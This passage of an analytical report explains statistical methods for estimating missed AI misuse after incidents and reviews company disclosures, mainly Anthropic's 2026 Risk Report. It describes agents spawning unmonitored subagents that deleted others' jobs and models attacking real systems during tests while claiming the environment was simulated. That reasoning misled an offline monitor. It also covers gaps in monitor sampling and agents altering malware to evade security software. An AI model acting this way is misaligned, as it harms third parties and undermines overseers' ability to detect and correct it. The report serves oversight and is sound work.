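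Researchers sometimes replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does whenever its classifier flags less than 3.2% of items. After an incident, readers could mistake such a zero for evidence that no abuse occurred, when it only means that the assumed false-alarm rate could account for all the flags.

The hypothetical company can avoid most of this difficulty because its reviewers read every flag. They found 1,800 false alarms among roughly 10,000,000 harmless exchanges. If they were right, the specificity is 0.99982, which rules out the other two rows of the table. The formula then reduces to confirmed cases divided by sensitivity, which gives 1,200 / 0.8 = 1,500. If the detector had flagged 300,000 exchanges, too many to read, the reviewers could have checked a random sample of the flags instead. When abuse is rare, checking the flags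 is far better than trusting a published specificity.

The sensitivity is then the main source of doubt. If it rests on 100 test requests, of which the detector caught 80, the range from sampling error alone is about 71% to 87%, which means between 1,380 and 1,690 harmful exchanges. That range assumes the test requests resemble what abusers sent. If they don't, and the true sensitivity is 40%, there would be 3,000 harmful exchanges.

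Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* discusses the medical version of this problem. Doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only after a positive test, so they don't learn how many ill people tested negative. An investigator can estimate how much abuse the rescan missed by reading some of the exchanges it didn't flag.

### Sampling what the rescan did not flag

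Suppose reviewers read 10,000 exchanges, chosen at random from the 9,997,000 that the detector did not flag, and find no abuse. If a share *p* of the unflagged exchanges involves abuse, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance drops to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, so reviewers who find no abuse can be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30, and credits the formula to Hanley. In the hypothetical case, the limit is 3/10,000 of 9,997,000 exchanges, or about 3,000 cases. Adding the 1,200 cases that reviewers confirmed gives an upper limit of about 4,200 in total.

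The limit is high because the sample is small compared with the traffic. If the estimate of 1,500 is right, about 300 harmful exchanges remain among those the detector didn't flag, and a sample of 10,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers who find nothing therefore can't tell whether 300 cases remain or none. To bring the limit down to 300, they would have to read 100,000 exchanges without finding any abuse. If they found a single case among the 10,000, the limit would rise to about 4,700.

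A random sample is even less informative about a small part of the traffic. Only about 100 of the 10,000 exchanges would be in language B, so the limit for that language would be 3% of its roughly 100,000 exchanges, again 3,000 cases. If the investigator instead draws 3,000 exchanges from language B and finds no abuse, the limit is 3/3,000 of 100,000, or 100 cases. This limit is much lower and takes less reading, but it doesn't cover the other 9,900,000 exchanges.

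Stratified sampling means drawing a separate sample from each of several parts of the traffic, called strata. It helps most when the investigator has a reason to suspect one stratum, such as the paired test result for language B. But the limits for separate strata shouldn't simply be added together. With ten strata of 1,000,000 exchanges and a clean sample of 1,000 from each, every stratum has a limit of 3,000, and the sum is 30,000. Yet the ten samples together are as good as one random sample of 10,000, which gives a limit of 3,000 for all the traffic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several cautious limits produces a much more cautious one than anyone intended.

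### How platforms sample for rare violations

Large platforms routinely estimate how much abuse they miss. Meta samples views on Facebook and Instagram, has people label the content, and takes more samples from places where violations are more common. For the rarest violations it publishes only an upper limit. Outsiders may want comparable figures under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes estimating the violations still visible on a platform from random or stratified samples with human labels.

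*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook calculated its limits for violations as rare as 1 item in 100,000. Reviewers labelled about 1,000 items a day for each group of policies, and on many days they found no violations. Bootstrapping, a common method of estimating uncertainty, repeatedly draws new samples from the labelled items. If those items contain no violations, neither will the new samples, so the method wrongly gives an upper limit of zero.

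Torabi and colleagues instead divide the items into 5 to 10 buckets by classifier score. For each bucket, they start with a weak assumption, equivalent to having already seen an equal fraction of one violating item and one harmless item. They then update it with the real labels and weight each bucket by its share of all items. The starting assumption keeps the limit above zero even when reviewers have found no violations. In simulations based on a policy with 3 violations per 10,000 items, the limit was reliable with more than 20,000 labels. With fewer labels, it tended to be too high, while the bootstrapped limit was much too low.

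Facebook also used these estimates to look for attacks. According to Torabi and colleagues, a sharp rise in prevalence usually meant that somebody was exploiting a vulnerability. An AI service that sampled its traffic this way could use the record to date the start of the affected window. It would have to sample fairly heavily, because with few labels per day it would need to pool many days to get a precise estimate, and pooling smooths out the rise. Facebook's specialists considered 30 days the longest period they could pool and still notice a major change.

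At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues sample items with a probability that rises with both the number of views and a classifier's risk score. They correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each sampled item by one divided by its chance of selection. An investigator could do the same by reading 1 in 100 exchanges with scores near the threshold and 1 in 2,000 of the rest, then counting each harmful exchange from the first group as 100 and each one from the second as 2,000. At Pinterest, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

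The method is riskier after an incident, because abuse that exploited a bias may have passed with a very low score. Most of it would then be in the group that reviewers sample least, where a single case adds 2,000 to the estimate and finding none rules out very little. The weights keep the estimate correct on average, but they can make it very imprecise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, giving the score a moderate influence on selection made the margin of error 46% narrower than using views alone. A much stronger influence made the margin 2.9 times as wide as the moderate one did. They also give every item at least a small chance of selection, including items without a score. An investigator needs the same rule, because without it the sample could never include exchanges on which the classifier didn't run.

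### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many cases both missed. The method comes from ecology, where a biologist estimating the number of fish in a lake tags and releases one catch, then checks how many fish in a second catch have tags. If most do, the first catch must have included a large share of the population. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease* explains how epidemiologists apply the same reasoning to disease registers.

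In the hypothetical case, staff run a second search that doesn't use the new detector, starting from user complaints and suspicious account behaviour. They confirm 500 harmful exchanges, 400 of which the rescan had already found. The rescan therefore found 400 of the 500, or 80%, of an apparently separate set of cases. If it found the same share of all cases, the total is

1,200 × 500 / 400 = 1,500.

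The two searches together found 1,300 cases. One search alone found 800, the other alone found 100, and both found the remaining 400. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives a formula for estimating how many cases both searches missed, which multiplies the first two counts and divides by the third. The result is 800 × 100 / 400 = 200, for a total of about 1,500 cases, with a usual 95% interval of about 1,450 to 1,550.

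That narrow interval allows only for chance. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four assumptions behind the estimate, and an investigation can easily violate each of them:

- The population has to be closed, which here means that both searches cover the same traffic under the same policy. If the second search also covers newer exchanges, a smaller share of its cases will overlap with the rescan, and the estimate for the affected window will be too high. If the company preserves the cases that the rescan found but keeps deleting other old exchanges, the second search will find too few new cases and the estimate will be too low.
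- Staff must be able to match cases between the searches, for instance by exchange identifier. Every match they overlook makes the estimate too high.
- The searches have to be independent. If staff start the second search from cases that the rescan found, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.
- Every case needs the same chance of being found within each search.

The last assumption almost never holds for abuse. Suppose there are 2,000 harmful exchanges, 1,000 of them open and 1,000 disguised. The rescan finds 90% of the open ones and 30% of the disguised ones, 1,200 in all. The second search finds 45% of the open ones and 5% of the disguised ones, 500 in all. If the searches are independent within each group, both find 405 open ones and 15 disguised ones, 420 in all. The estimate is then 1,200 × 500 / 420, or about 1,430, which is still about 570 too low.

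The error can be much larger than that. If another 2,000 exchanges used a disguise that neither search could recognise, the counts in the original case would still be 1,200, 500 and 400, and the estimate would still be 1,500, although the true total was 3,500. The Rogan-Gladen correction would also still give 1,500 if the test requests used to measure sensitivity lacked that disguise, so the agreement between the two methods wouldn't reveal the error. The random sample might not reveal it either, since a sample of 10,000 would still contain no abuse about 10% of the time. But if the investigator suspected that the hidden cases were all in language B, the separate sample of 3,000 exchanges would be a good test, because it would contain about 60 of them if the suspicion were right.

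Health researchers regularly encounter dependent sources. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the doctors who record a diagnosis in hospital data often also report the case to other registers, which makes the estimated total too low. It recommends using at least three sources. With three, researchers can fit models in which some pairs depend on each other, and *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* considered eight such models. But a third search doesn't reveal cases that none of the three can find, and *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites the warning that nobody can directly test whether sources are independent or whether all cases are equally likely to be detected.

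This makes capture-recapture more useful as a warning of missed abuse than as a final count. If the second search had confirmed 500 cases and the rescan had found only 100 of them, the rescan would have missed a lot of abuse, unless faulty matching or newer traffic in the second search explained the small overlap. A large overlap is weaker evidence that the rescan missed little, because shared blind spots can also produce one.

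### Errors by the reviewers

All these estimates depend on reviewers' decisions about which exchanges are harmful, and reviewers also make mistakes. Meta may have two people review a sample, with a third to settle disagreements. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared a single trained reviewer with a majority vote of three, using specialists' decisions as the standard. The majority's F1 was 3.4 points higher in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another.

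Language models can review far more exchanges, but their errors vary by model. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 caught a smaller share of violations than the single human reviewer, by 14.0 and 4.1 percentage points in the two areas. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught a larger share, by 4.0 and 8.2 points, but its false-alarm rate was also 3 to 4 points higher. A majority vote of three models came within 1.8 points of the human reviewer's F1 in one area and 0.6 in the other.

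Some automated reviewers err mainly by raising false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025) checked a language model's verdicts on 500 answers against human labels. The model missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the topic harmlessly. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect human rights, the judge models Grok, Gemini and Fanar instead missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them. Under some instructions, Fanar had 20 misses for every false alarm.

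These differences would change the count in the hypothetical case. Suppose an automated reviewer had confirmed 1,200 of the 3,000 flags. With the error rates from *SARSteer*, the Rogan-Gladen formula, applied to the flags alone, gives about 930 real cases. With those of the GPT-5.4 classifier in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, it gives about 1,320. That classifier decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same point, and it missed 9 of 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others. Neither set of error rates comes from reviewing abuse after an incident, so the company would have to measure its own reviewer's error rates.

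It would also have to measure them on the right material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared older safety judges with human labels on answers that models gave under attack. The judges did little better than chance, although earlier tests on ordinary answers had shown high agreement with people. The study used only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which makes them harder to judge than average. But a reviewer of a rescan's flags would face a similar selection. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models recognise explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. One overall error rate could therefore be wrong for a financial scam in language B.

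Asking several models to vote helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, *ρ* was 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found kinds of request on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

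A reviewer's misses also weaken the rule of three, which assumes that reviewers recognise any abuse in the sample. If they recognise only half, finding nothing in 10,000 exchanges leaves up to about 6,000 cases instead of 3,000. A reviewer that never flags anything provides no information. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report such a failure in *Catching One in Five*, where an automated check reviewed their company's ordering agent for food and drink. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check reported none of the 23 distinct defects that people confirmed. Because the flagged rate was zero, the Rogan-Gladen correction could not give a useful estimate.

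The model inside that check wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125 of 220 later conversations, but its scoring form had no category for most of these faults, and the final pass or fail didn't depend on its scores. An investigator should therefore read some of an automated reviewer's written comments as well as its verdicts. One judge in *UDHRBench* had a safety filter that often refused to assess the cases that contained violations. Investigators should send such cases to a human reviewer, because leaving them out of the count or recording them as harmless may remove the worst exchanges from the estimate.

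False alarms and missed cases can cancel out in a total. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* raised 8 false alarms and missed 16 real cases, so its count was only 8 too low even though it was wrong about 24 items. That may be accurate enough for estimating the extent of abuse, but not for deciding whose account to suspend.

### Exchanges, accounts and victims

An estimate of 1,500 harmful exchanges could mean that 1,500 people each asked once or that one person asked 1,500 times. Meta chooses what to count based on how it expects the harm to occur. For most violations it counts views, because a post may reach a million people or nobody. For fake accounts it samples active accounts, because it assumes each one does harm even if nobody sees its posts.

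The three units also need different samples. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 3,000 remaining abusive exchanges, which could have come from anywhere between 1 and 3,000 accounts. To estimate an upper limit on the number of abusive accounts, the investigator has to sample accounts. Suppose the 10,000,000 exchanges came from 400,000 accounts. If reviewers choose 4,000 accounts at random, read everything those accounts sent and find no abuse, they can be 95% confident that at most about 300 abusive accounts remain. At an average of 25 exchanges per account, this means reading about 100,000 exchanges, ten times as many as before.

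A rescan is more likely to find accounts with many harmful exchanges than accounts with one. At a sensitivity of 80%, it misses an account with one harmful exchange 20% of the time, but an account with three only 0.8% of the time, if misses are independent. The accounts found will therefore underrepresent people who tried something once. But if an account disguised its requests the same way every time, the detector may miss all of them, and even a very active abuser could go undetected.

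Repeated cases also distort comparisons between two searches, because an account with hundreds of harmful exchanges can make up most of the overlap. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* included some patients who had whooping cough more than once, so it repeated part of the analysis with one randomly chosen episode per person. The result barely changed. An investigator can do the same with one harmful exchange per account. If the estimated sensitivity changes a lot, a few very active accounts probably had a large effect on the original estimate.

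Victims are the hardest to count because the service's records describe the user but usually not the people harmed. One fraudulent letter may go to thousands of people, while the abuser may never send any of fifty drafts of another. Multiplying the number of harmful exchanges by an average number of victims would hide this variation. The investigator needs outside lists, such as police complaints or bank reports, and can estimate the total from two of them by capture-recapture if both identify victims well enough to match. The estimate will still be too low if the same people tend to report to both, and it will leave out victims who never realised they had been defrauded.

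## What companies found when they searched their own records

Searches of stored traffic seldom include the error rates and random samples needed for a good estimate. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic, which published a Risk Report in August 2026 covering events up to 15 July. The Next Web noted at the time that no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. Anthropic chose the records, ran the searches, judged the results and decided what to publish.

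Some of what companies disclose from their own records is more credible than most self-reporting because it embarrasses them. The blogger thezvi (2026), writing in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic reported, but had not expected the company to disclose them all. However, Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 compare a draft of the company's report with internal records. The comparison produced two criticisms: one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic had redacted an entire incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway.

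### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Outside vendors supply Anthropic with people who talk to its models and rate their answers. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

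The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admits that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less demanding kind of attacker it plans for, someone who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

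A flag meant only for internal use caused the gap. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing from this traffic reached a reviewer. The gap ended in the same month that an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained a key on these platforms. The Next Web treats the gap and the contractors' access as separate failures and doesn't report that one led to the discovery of the other.

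Counting blocks might have revealed the gap much earlier. In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that Cunningham and colleagues described, the classifier system marked 0.05% of exchanges for refusal. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 blocks, or roughly 200 a day, most of them false alarms. Contractors' traffic is different and the classifiers changed over the eleven months, so the real number could have been far from 200. But it would not have been zero, so a daily count for each route into the service would have shown from the start that blocks were missing.

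Anthropic had no verdicts to look up, so it had to go back to the conversations. It instructed Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent on the platforms in the period and flag harmful biological content. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, specifies that the review covered retained transcripts. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 of them as high risk.

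| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Anthropic staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read. They found a handful of conversations that Anthropic calls potentially dual-use, meaning the content could serve either legitimate or harmful work. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short.

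### What the clean result can rule out

The result is good evidence against widespread, open misuse. Unlike in an ordinary rescan, no classifier had already removed the obvious abuse from these transcripts. If a contractor had openly asked for help with a weapon, the request would still be there, and a capable model should recognise it easily.

Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is gives an error rate for Sonnet 5 on this task, but even a mediocre detector would probably have found some of these requests if they had been common. If misses are independent, a detector that catches half of all harmful transcripts has about a 3% chance of missing five out of five. One that catches only a tenth has about a 5% chance of missing 29 out of 29.

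These figures don't apply to people who disguised what they were doing, because a detector that misses one disguised request will probably miss others like it. They also don't apply to people who spread a project over many conversations, each harmless by itself, because a rescan that flags transcripts one at a time can miss the larger project, just as a classifier that checks one exchange at a time can.

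For the same reason, the shortness of the conversations is less reassuring than it sounds. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasoned that serious help with a biological weapon would take sustained, repeated use over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of about 2,700 each, so many of the contractors had sustained, repeated access, even if each conversation was brief. To test the argument, Anthropic would need to group the transcripts by contractor and look for people who kept returning to related topics. thezvi also doubts that serious help would take weeks of use, since someone stuck on one particular problem might need only one good answer.

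The red-teaming transcripts are also hard to judge. Anthropic writes in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person could have explained every dangerous question as part of the job, and the review would have counted the conversations among the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Staff read 30 of these. A random sample of 30 with no concerning transcripts is compatible with up to about 35 in the whole group. Even reading all 378 might not reveal misuse, since a red-teamer's job is to write requests that look dangerous. Reviewers would have to check whether the questions matched the assignment, and whether the person kept asking for technical detail after the model had already failed the test.

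Anthropic could have used the same transcripts to estimate the missing error rate. It knows which exercises it commissioned, so it could count the red-teaming transcripts in which a model gave harmful biological help and work out what share of them Sonnet 5 flagged. The clean result for everyone else would be quite strong if Sonnet 5 flagged 378 out of 400, but much weaker if it flagged 378 out of 4,000. Red-teamers may write more openly than real abusers do, so the share would probably overstate how much real abuse Sonnet 5 catches, but it would still be better than no figure.

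"No evidence of concerning misuse" is therefore a fair description of the 62 transcripts and a reasonable basis for thinking that few contractors openly sought weapons, but it can't exclude one careful person among 50,000. There is some reason to take that possibility seriously because people try this elsewhere. WDBO (2026), a radio station's news site, reports that Anthropic found unnamed people trying to get its models' help with work that might have led to a biological weapon. Those cases occurred between December 2025 and August 2026, overlapping the last months of the gap.

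The discovery led Anthropic to think it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, the company had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. thezvi agrees that this is the right concern and says that if he heard someone had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether, without any jailbreak.

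### The key to Mythos Preview

Contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview through a data collection platform, and the access path stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day.

The 90 minutes measure how quickly the company responded to an outside tip, which came only after weeks of use. The figure doesn't measure the company's ability to notice such access unaided. Anthropic reports that nobody took the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), reached customer data or breached its core networks. ai.rud.is adds that the access ran through the vendors' environment, not the service that ordinary customers use.

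The scope of this case is much easier to establish than that of the 133 million exchanges. It involved one key, a few people and a period of weeks, so staff might be able to read everything. thezvi reports that Anthropic reviewed the logs and that this supported its view that the risk was low. None of the three accounts gives the number of exchanges in those logs or describes how staff reviewed them.

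A log review also finds only the kinds of misuse that reviewers look for. thezvi thinks the contractors' key was unlikely to be used for biological weapons and worries more about distillation, which means training another model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can consist entirely of harmless questions, so a search for dangerous biology could find nothing while somebody copied the model's abilities. The volume of output is a better sign of distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the other model. Counting the transcripts produced with the key would show whether there were enough to meet the first condition.

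In another incident from the same report, Anthropic had no record to review. The company neither logged nor monitored the AI use of one employee, who gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) an open-ended job on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. ai.rud.is points out that the damage revealed the agents. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

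### The search that missed an incident

Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models during cybersecurity tests, which normally run without the safeguards that protect its released models. Nobody was evading a classifier, but the case is relevant because the company later found that its first search was incomplete, and such findings rarely become public.

thezvi writes that Anthropic noticed the break-ins only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. There were about 141,000 transcripts to check and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so, as Anthropic (2026) explains in a later assessment, it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. While only the three incidents disclosed in July were public, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked the company whether it could affirm that there were no others.

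The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that this case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and went undiscovered from January until August.

The list of transcripts to search omitted the one that mattered, so a better detector would not have helped. Taking a random sample of the 141,000, however large, or measuring an error rate on them would not have revealed the omission either. It came to light through a second list, which staff drew up for another purpose when they assembled transcripts for METR. An investigator can make this comparison deliberately by having two people compile the list of affected traffic from different records, such as billing data and network logs, and then examining every item that appears on only one list.

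For its second search, Anthropic cast a much wider net. The 481 million transcripts included everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
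2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, though this doesn't rule out milder ones. The result is more convincing than that of the first search, mainly because the scan's first stage relies on physical traces of a connection, which a model that reaches the internet can hardly avoid leaving. But four incidents are a very small test of sensitivity, since a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The same outside partner had also built all the evaluations involved, and a misconfiguration had left each of them connected, so the scan might do worse on incidents with a different cause.

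The total also depends on whether one counts incidents or test runs. Anthropic reports four incidents, but one consisted of four runs of the same test against the same target, so there were seven runs in all. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

### Records that mislead the reviewer

In July, Anthropic described the incidents in the first three transcripts as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written in their reasoning that the internet they could see was a simulation. It now thinks that reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

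It reached this view partly through an experiment much like a paired test. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and compared what it did. Clearer evidence that the environment was real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The experiment separated the two cases more clearly than reading the transcripts alone would have.

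An investigator who reads users' requests has the same problem. A statement that the user is testing a customer's network with permission may be true, or it may be there to persuade the model and anyone who later reads the log. Automated reviewers can be persuaded too. Anthropic tried several monitors on the incidents to see which would have caught them:

| Safeguard | Result on the incidents |
|---|---|
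| New live monitors that block actions | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

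The offline monitors missed the worst incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to judge that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. The wider scan seems to have had less of this weakness, or none, since it found the incident again. Still, the miss is a good reason to have at least one reviewer judge a model's actions without seeing its explanation, or a user's request without seeing the stated purpose, and to look closely at cases where that judgment differs from one made with the information included.

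### Losses in routine monitoring

Anthropic also searches its internal traffic continuously, and some information is available about the errors in this search. Two Claude-based monitors check samples of what staff and agents do with its models. According to ai.rud.is, the monitors read all extended-reasoning output from the most common agent software, 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of everything else.

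ai.rud.is observes that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's raised estimate of misalignment risk all happened where the rate was 0.2%. At that rate, if 100 harmful exchanges occur, the chance that the monitor reads even one of them is about 18%. A sample this thin can still support an estimate of extent, because each case found stands for about 500. It is nearly useless for finding rare cases one by one.

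The monitors flag far more cases than people can read, so a second stage filters out common false alarms before staff review about 50 cases a week. thezvi calls the first stage mostly excellent. The second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discards many true cases, and in two instances most of them.

That trade-off can be sensible for daily monitoring. If the second stage cuts false alarms from 9,250 a week to 50, staff can read them all, and they will probably see a recurring problem eventually. Losing true cases is much more serious when investigators are counting cases after an incident. If the second stage discards 60% of the true cases, 20 confirmed cases imply about 50, but an investigator who doesn't know the discard rate will report 20. thezvi adds that the effect depends on which cases are lost. Random losses only delay detection, whereas losses that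 follow a pattern can let a misaligned model or a person avoid it.

An investigator can avoid the problem by reading a random sample of the first-stage flags that the second stage rejected and adding the estimated number of true cases to the total. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that offline monitoring now covers most other forms of internal agent use of the company's most advanced models. This wider coverage would help with the thinly sampled traffic, but it does not change which flags the second stage rejects.

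### Attacks by outsiders

Of these cases, deliberate misuse by outsiders is the closest to somebody exploiting a classifier's weakness. In November 2025 Anthropic described GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. Anthropic reports that by September 2026 every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals, was working in the same way. Publicly available software now reproduces much of the set-up. Two accounts that run attacks in the same way may therefore be unrelated, and an investigator who groups accounts by method could attribute many people's work to one organisation.

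The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that the cases have ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The cases include only people Anthropic caught, and Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel it has identified, not as typical misuse. They therefore can't show how common misuse is or which kinds most often get past the classifiers.

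Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and mentions the safeguards on them. The safeguards may well be part of the reason, but fewer attackers also had a chance to use these models, because Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was available for only about a third of the period, and Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. Attackers on those models could also have been better at avoiding detection. To compare the models fairly, Anthropic would have to report detected misuse per million exchanges and explain how thoroughly it searched each model's traffic.

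One of the larger cases involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, whose activity it considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group used Claude throughout its operations, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, so Anthropic could reconstruct much of their scope from the group's planning, reconnaissance and live attacks. These pointed to more than 20 targeted organisations. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority.

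Even with such detailed records, the total depends on what counts as a target. Anthropic also reports that the group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, and that it obtained mail from at least eight organisations in a separate campaign. Scanning, planning an attack and stealing mail are different degrees of harm, and counting each gives a different number. All the figures are minimums, since the group may have done part of its work with other AI services or without any. Microsoft's own report, published in July 2026, supports one part of the account, the method that the group used to infect hotel guests' devices.

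The evasion Anthropic describes in this case targeted the victims' security software. When a security product detected one of the group's tools, AI agents altered the tool until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic's account does not explain how the requests got past Claude's own safeguards. Outside readers therefore can't tell whether the safeguards missed the requests by chance, the group exploited a bias in the safeguards, or the requests looked like ordinary software development, which the policy allows.

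The evidence on victims also varies in strength within a single case. Anthropic uses the name GTG-50014 for several clusters of criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it.

| Victim | What Anthropic reports | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Technology provider | The criminals took over a terabyte, including millions of payment card records | Theft |
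| Airline | They accessed systems holding tens of millions of passenger records | Access, with the amount taken unknown |
| Energy company | They claimed that they could control chargers in customers' homes | A claim, which extortionists have reason to exaggerate |

Adding the three together would produce a very large victim count with no clear meaning. It would be more careful to count the three kinds separately and move a case from one to another only when the victim's own records supported it.

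The same case shows that the number of abusive accounts is a poor measure of the number of victims. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. In a similar break-in, a criminal took data from thousands of customer organisations. A company that measured abuse by counting banned accounts would have counted each break-in as one.

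Requests made with stolen AI keys look at first like an honest customer's. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts and keys against the customers who owned them, and that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. A classifier may classify each request in such an attack correctly and still let the attack through. Counting only the requests it misclassified would then understate the abuse.

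### Bias tests and error rates

The searches differ in whether a biased classifier could have been to blame, and in how much the companies disclose about errors in their searches.

| Search | Could classifier bias have caused it? | What Anthropic counted | Test of the search or of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' exchanges | No, the biology classifiers did not run | Flagged transcripts | None reported |
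| Key to Mythos Preview | Not for biology, where nothing blocked requests | No count reported | None reported |
| Evaluation transcripts | No, the models ran without cyber safeguards | Incidents and runs | Wider scan found all four known incidents; monitors tried on the incidents |
| Routine internal monitoring | Possibly, if a monitor misses a particular kind of behaviour | Cases for manual review | Losses in the second stage |
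| GTG-20006 | Possibly | Organisations and stolen records | None reported |

None of these accounts includes a paired test of a safety classifier. This is reasonable for the first three searches, because the relevant classifiers were off and testing their biases would not have explained anything. For GTG-20006, however, Anthropic had both the group's requests and the classifiers, so it could have compared the requests that passed with equally harmful versions in another language or format. It may have done so privately, since it says it used what it learned in each case to strengthen its safeguards.

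A good reason not to publish everything such a test finds is that a list of the languages and formats in which a classifier is weakest would help the next attacker. Similarly, Anthropic withholds the known weaknesses of its internal monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, it wants to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

Publishing overall error rates carries much less of that risk. Anthropic could publish the share of red-teamers' harmful transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged without revealing what any of them contained. Readers could then judge how much they can infer from the 62 harmless-looking transcripts about the rest of the 133 million exchanges.

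## Testing a reported bypass and its repair

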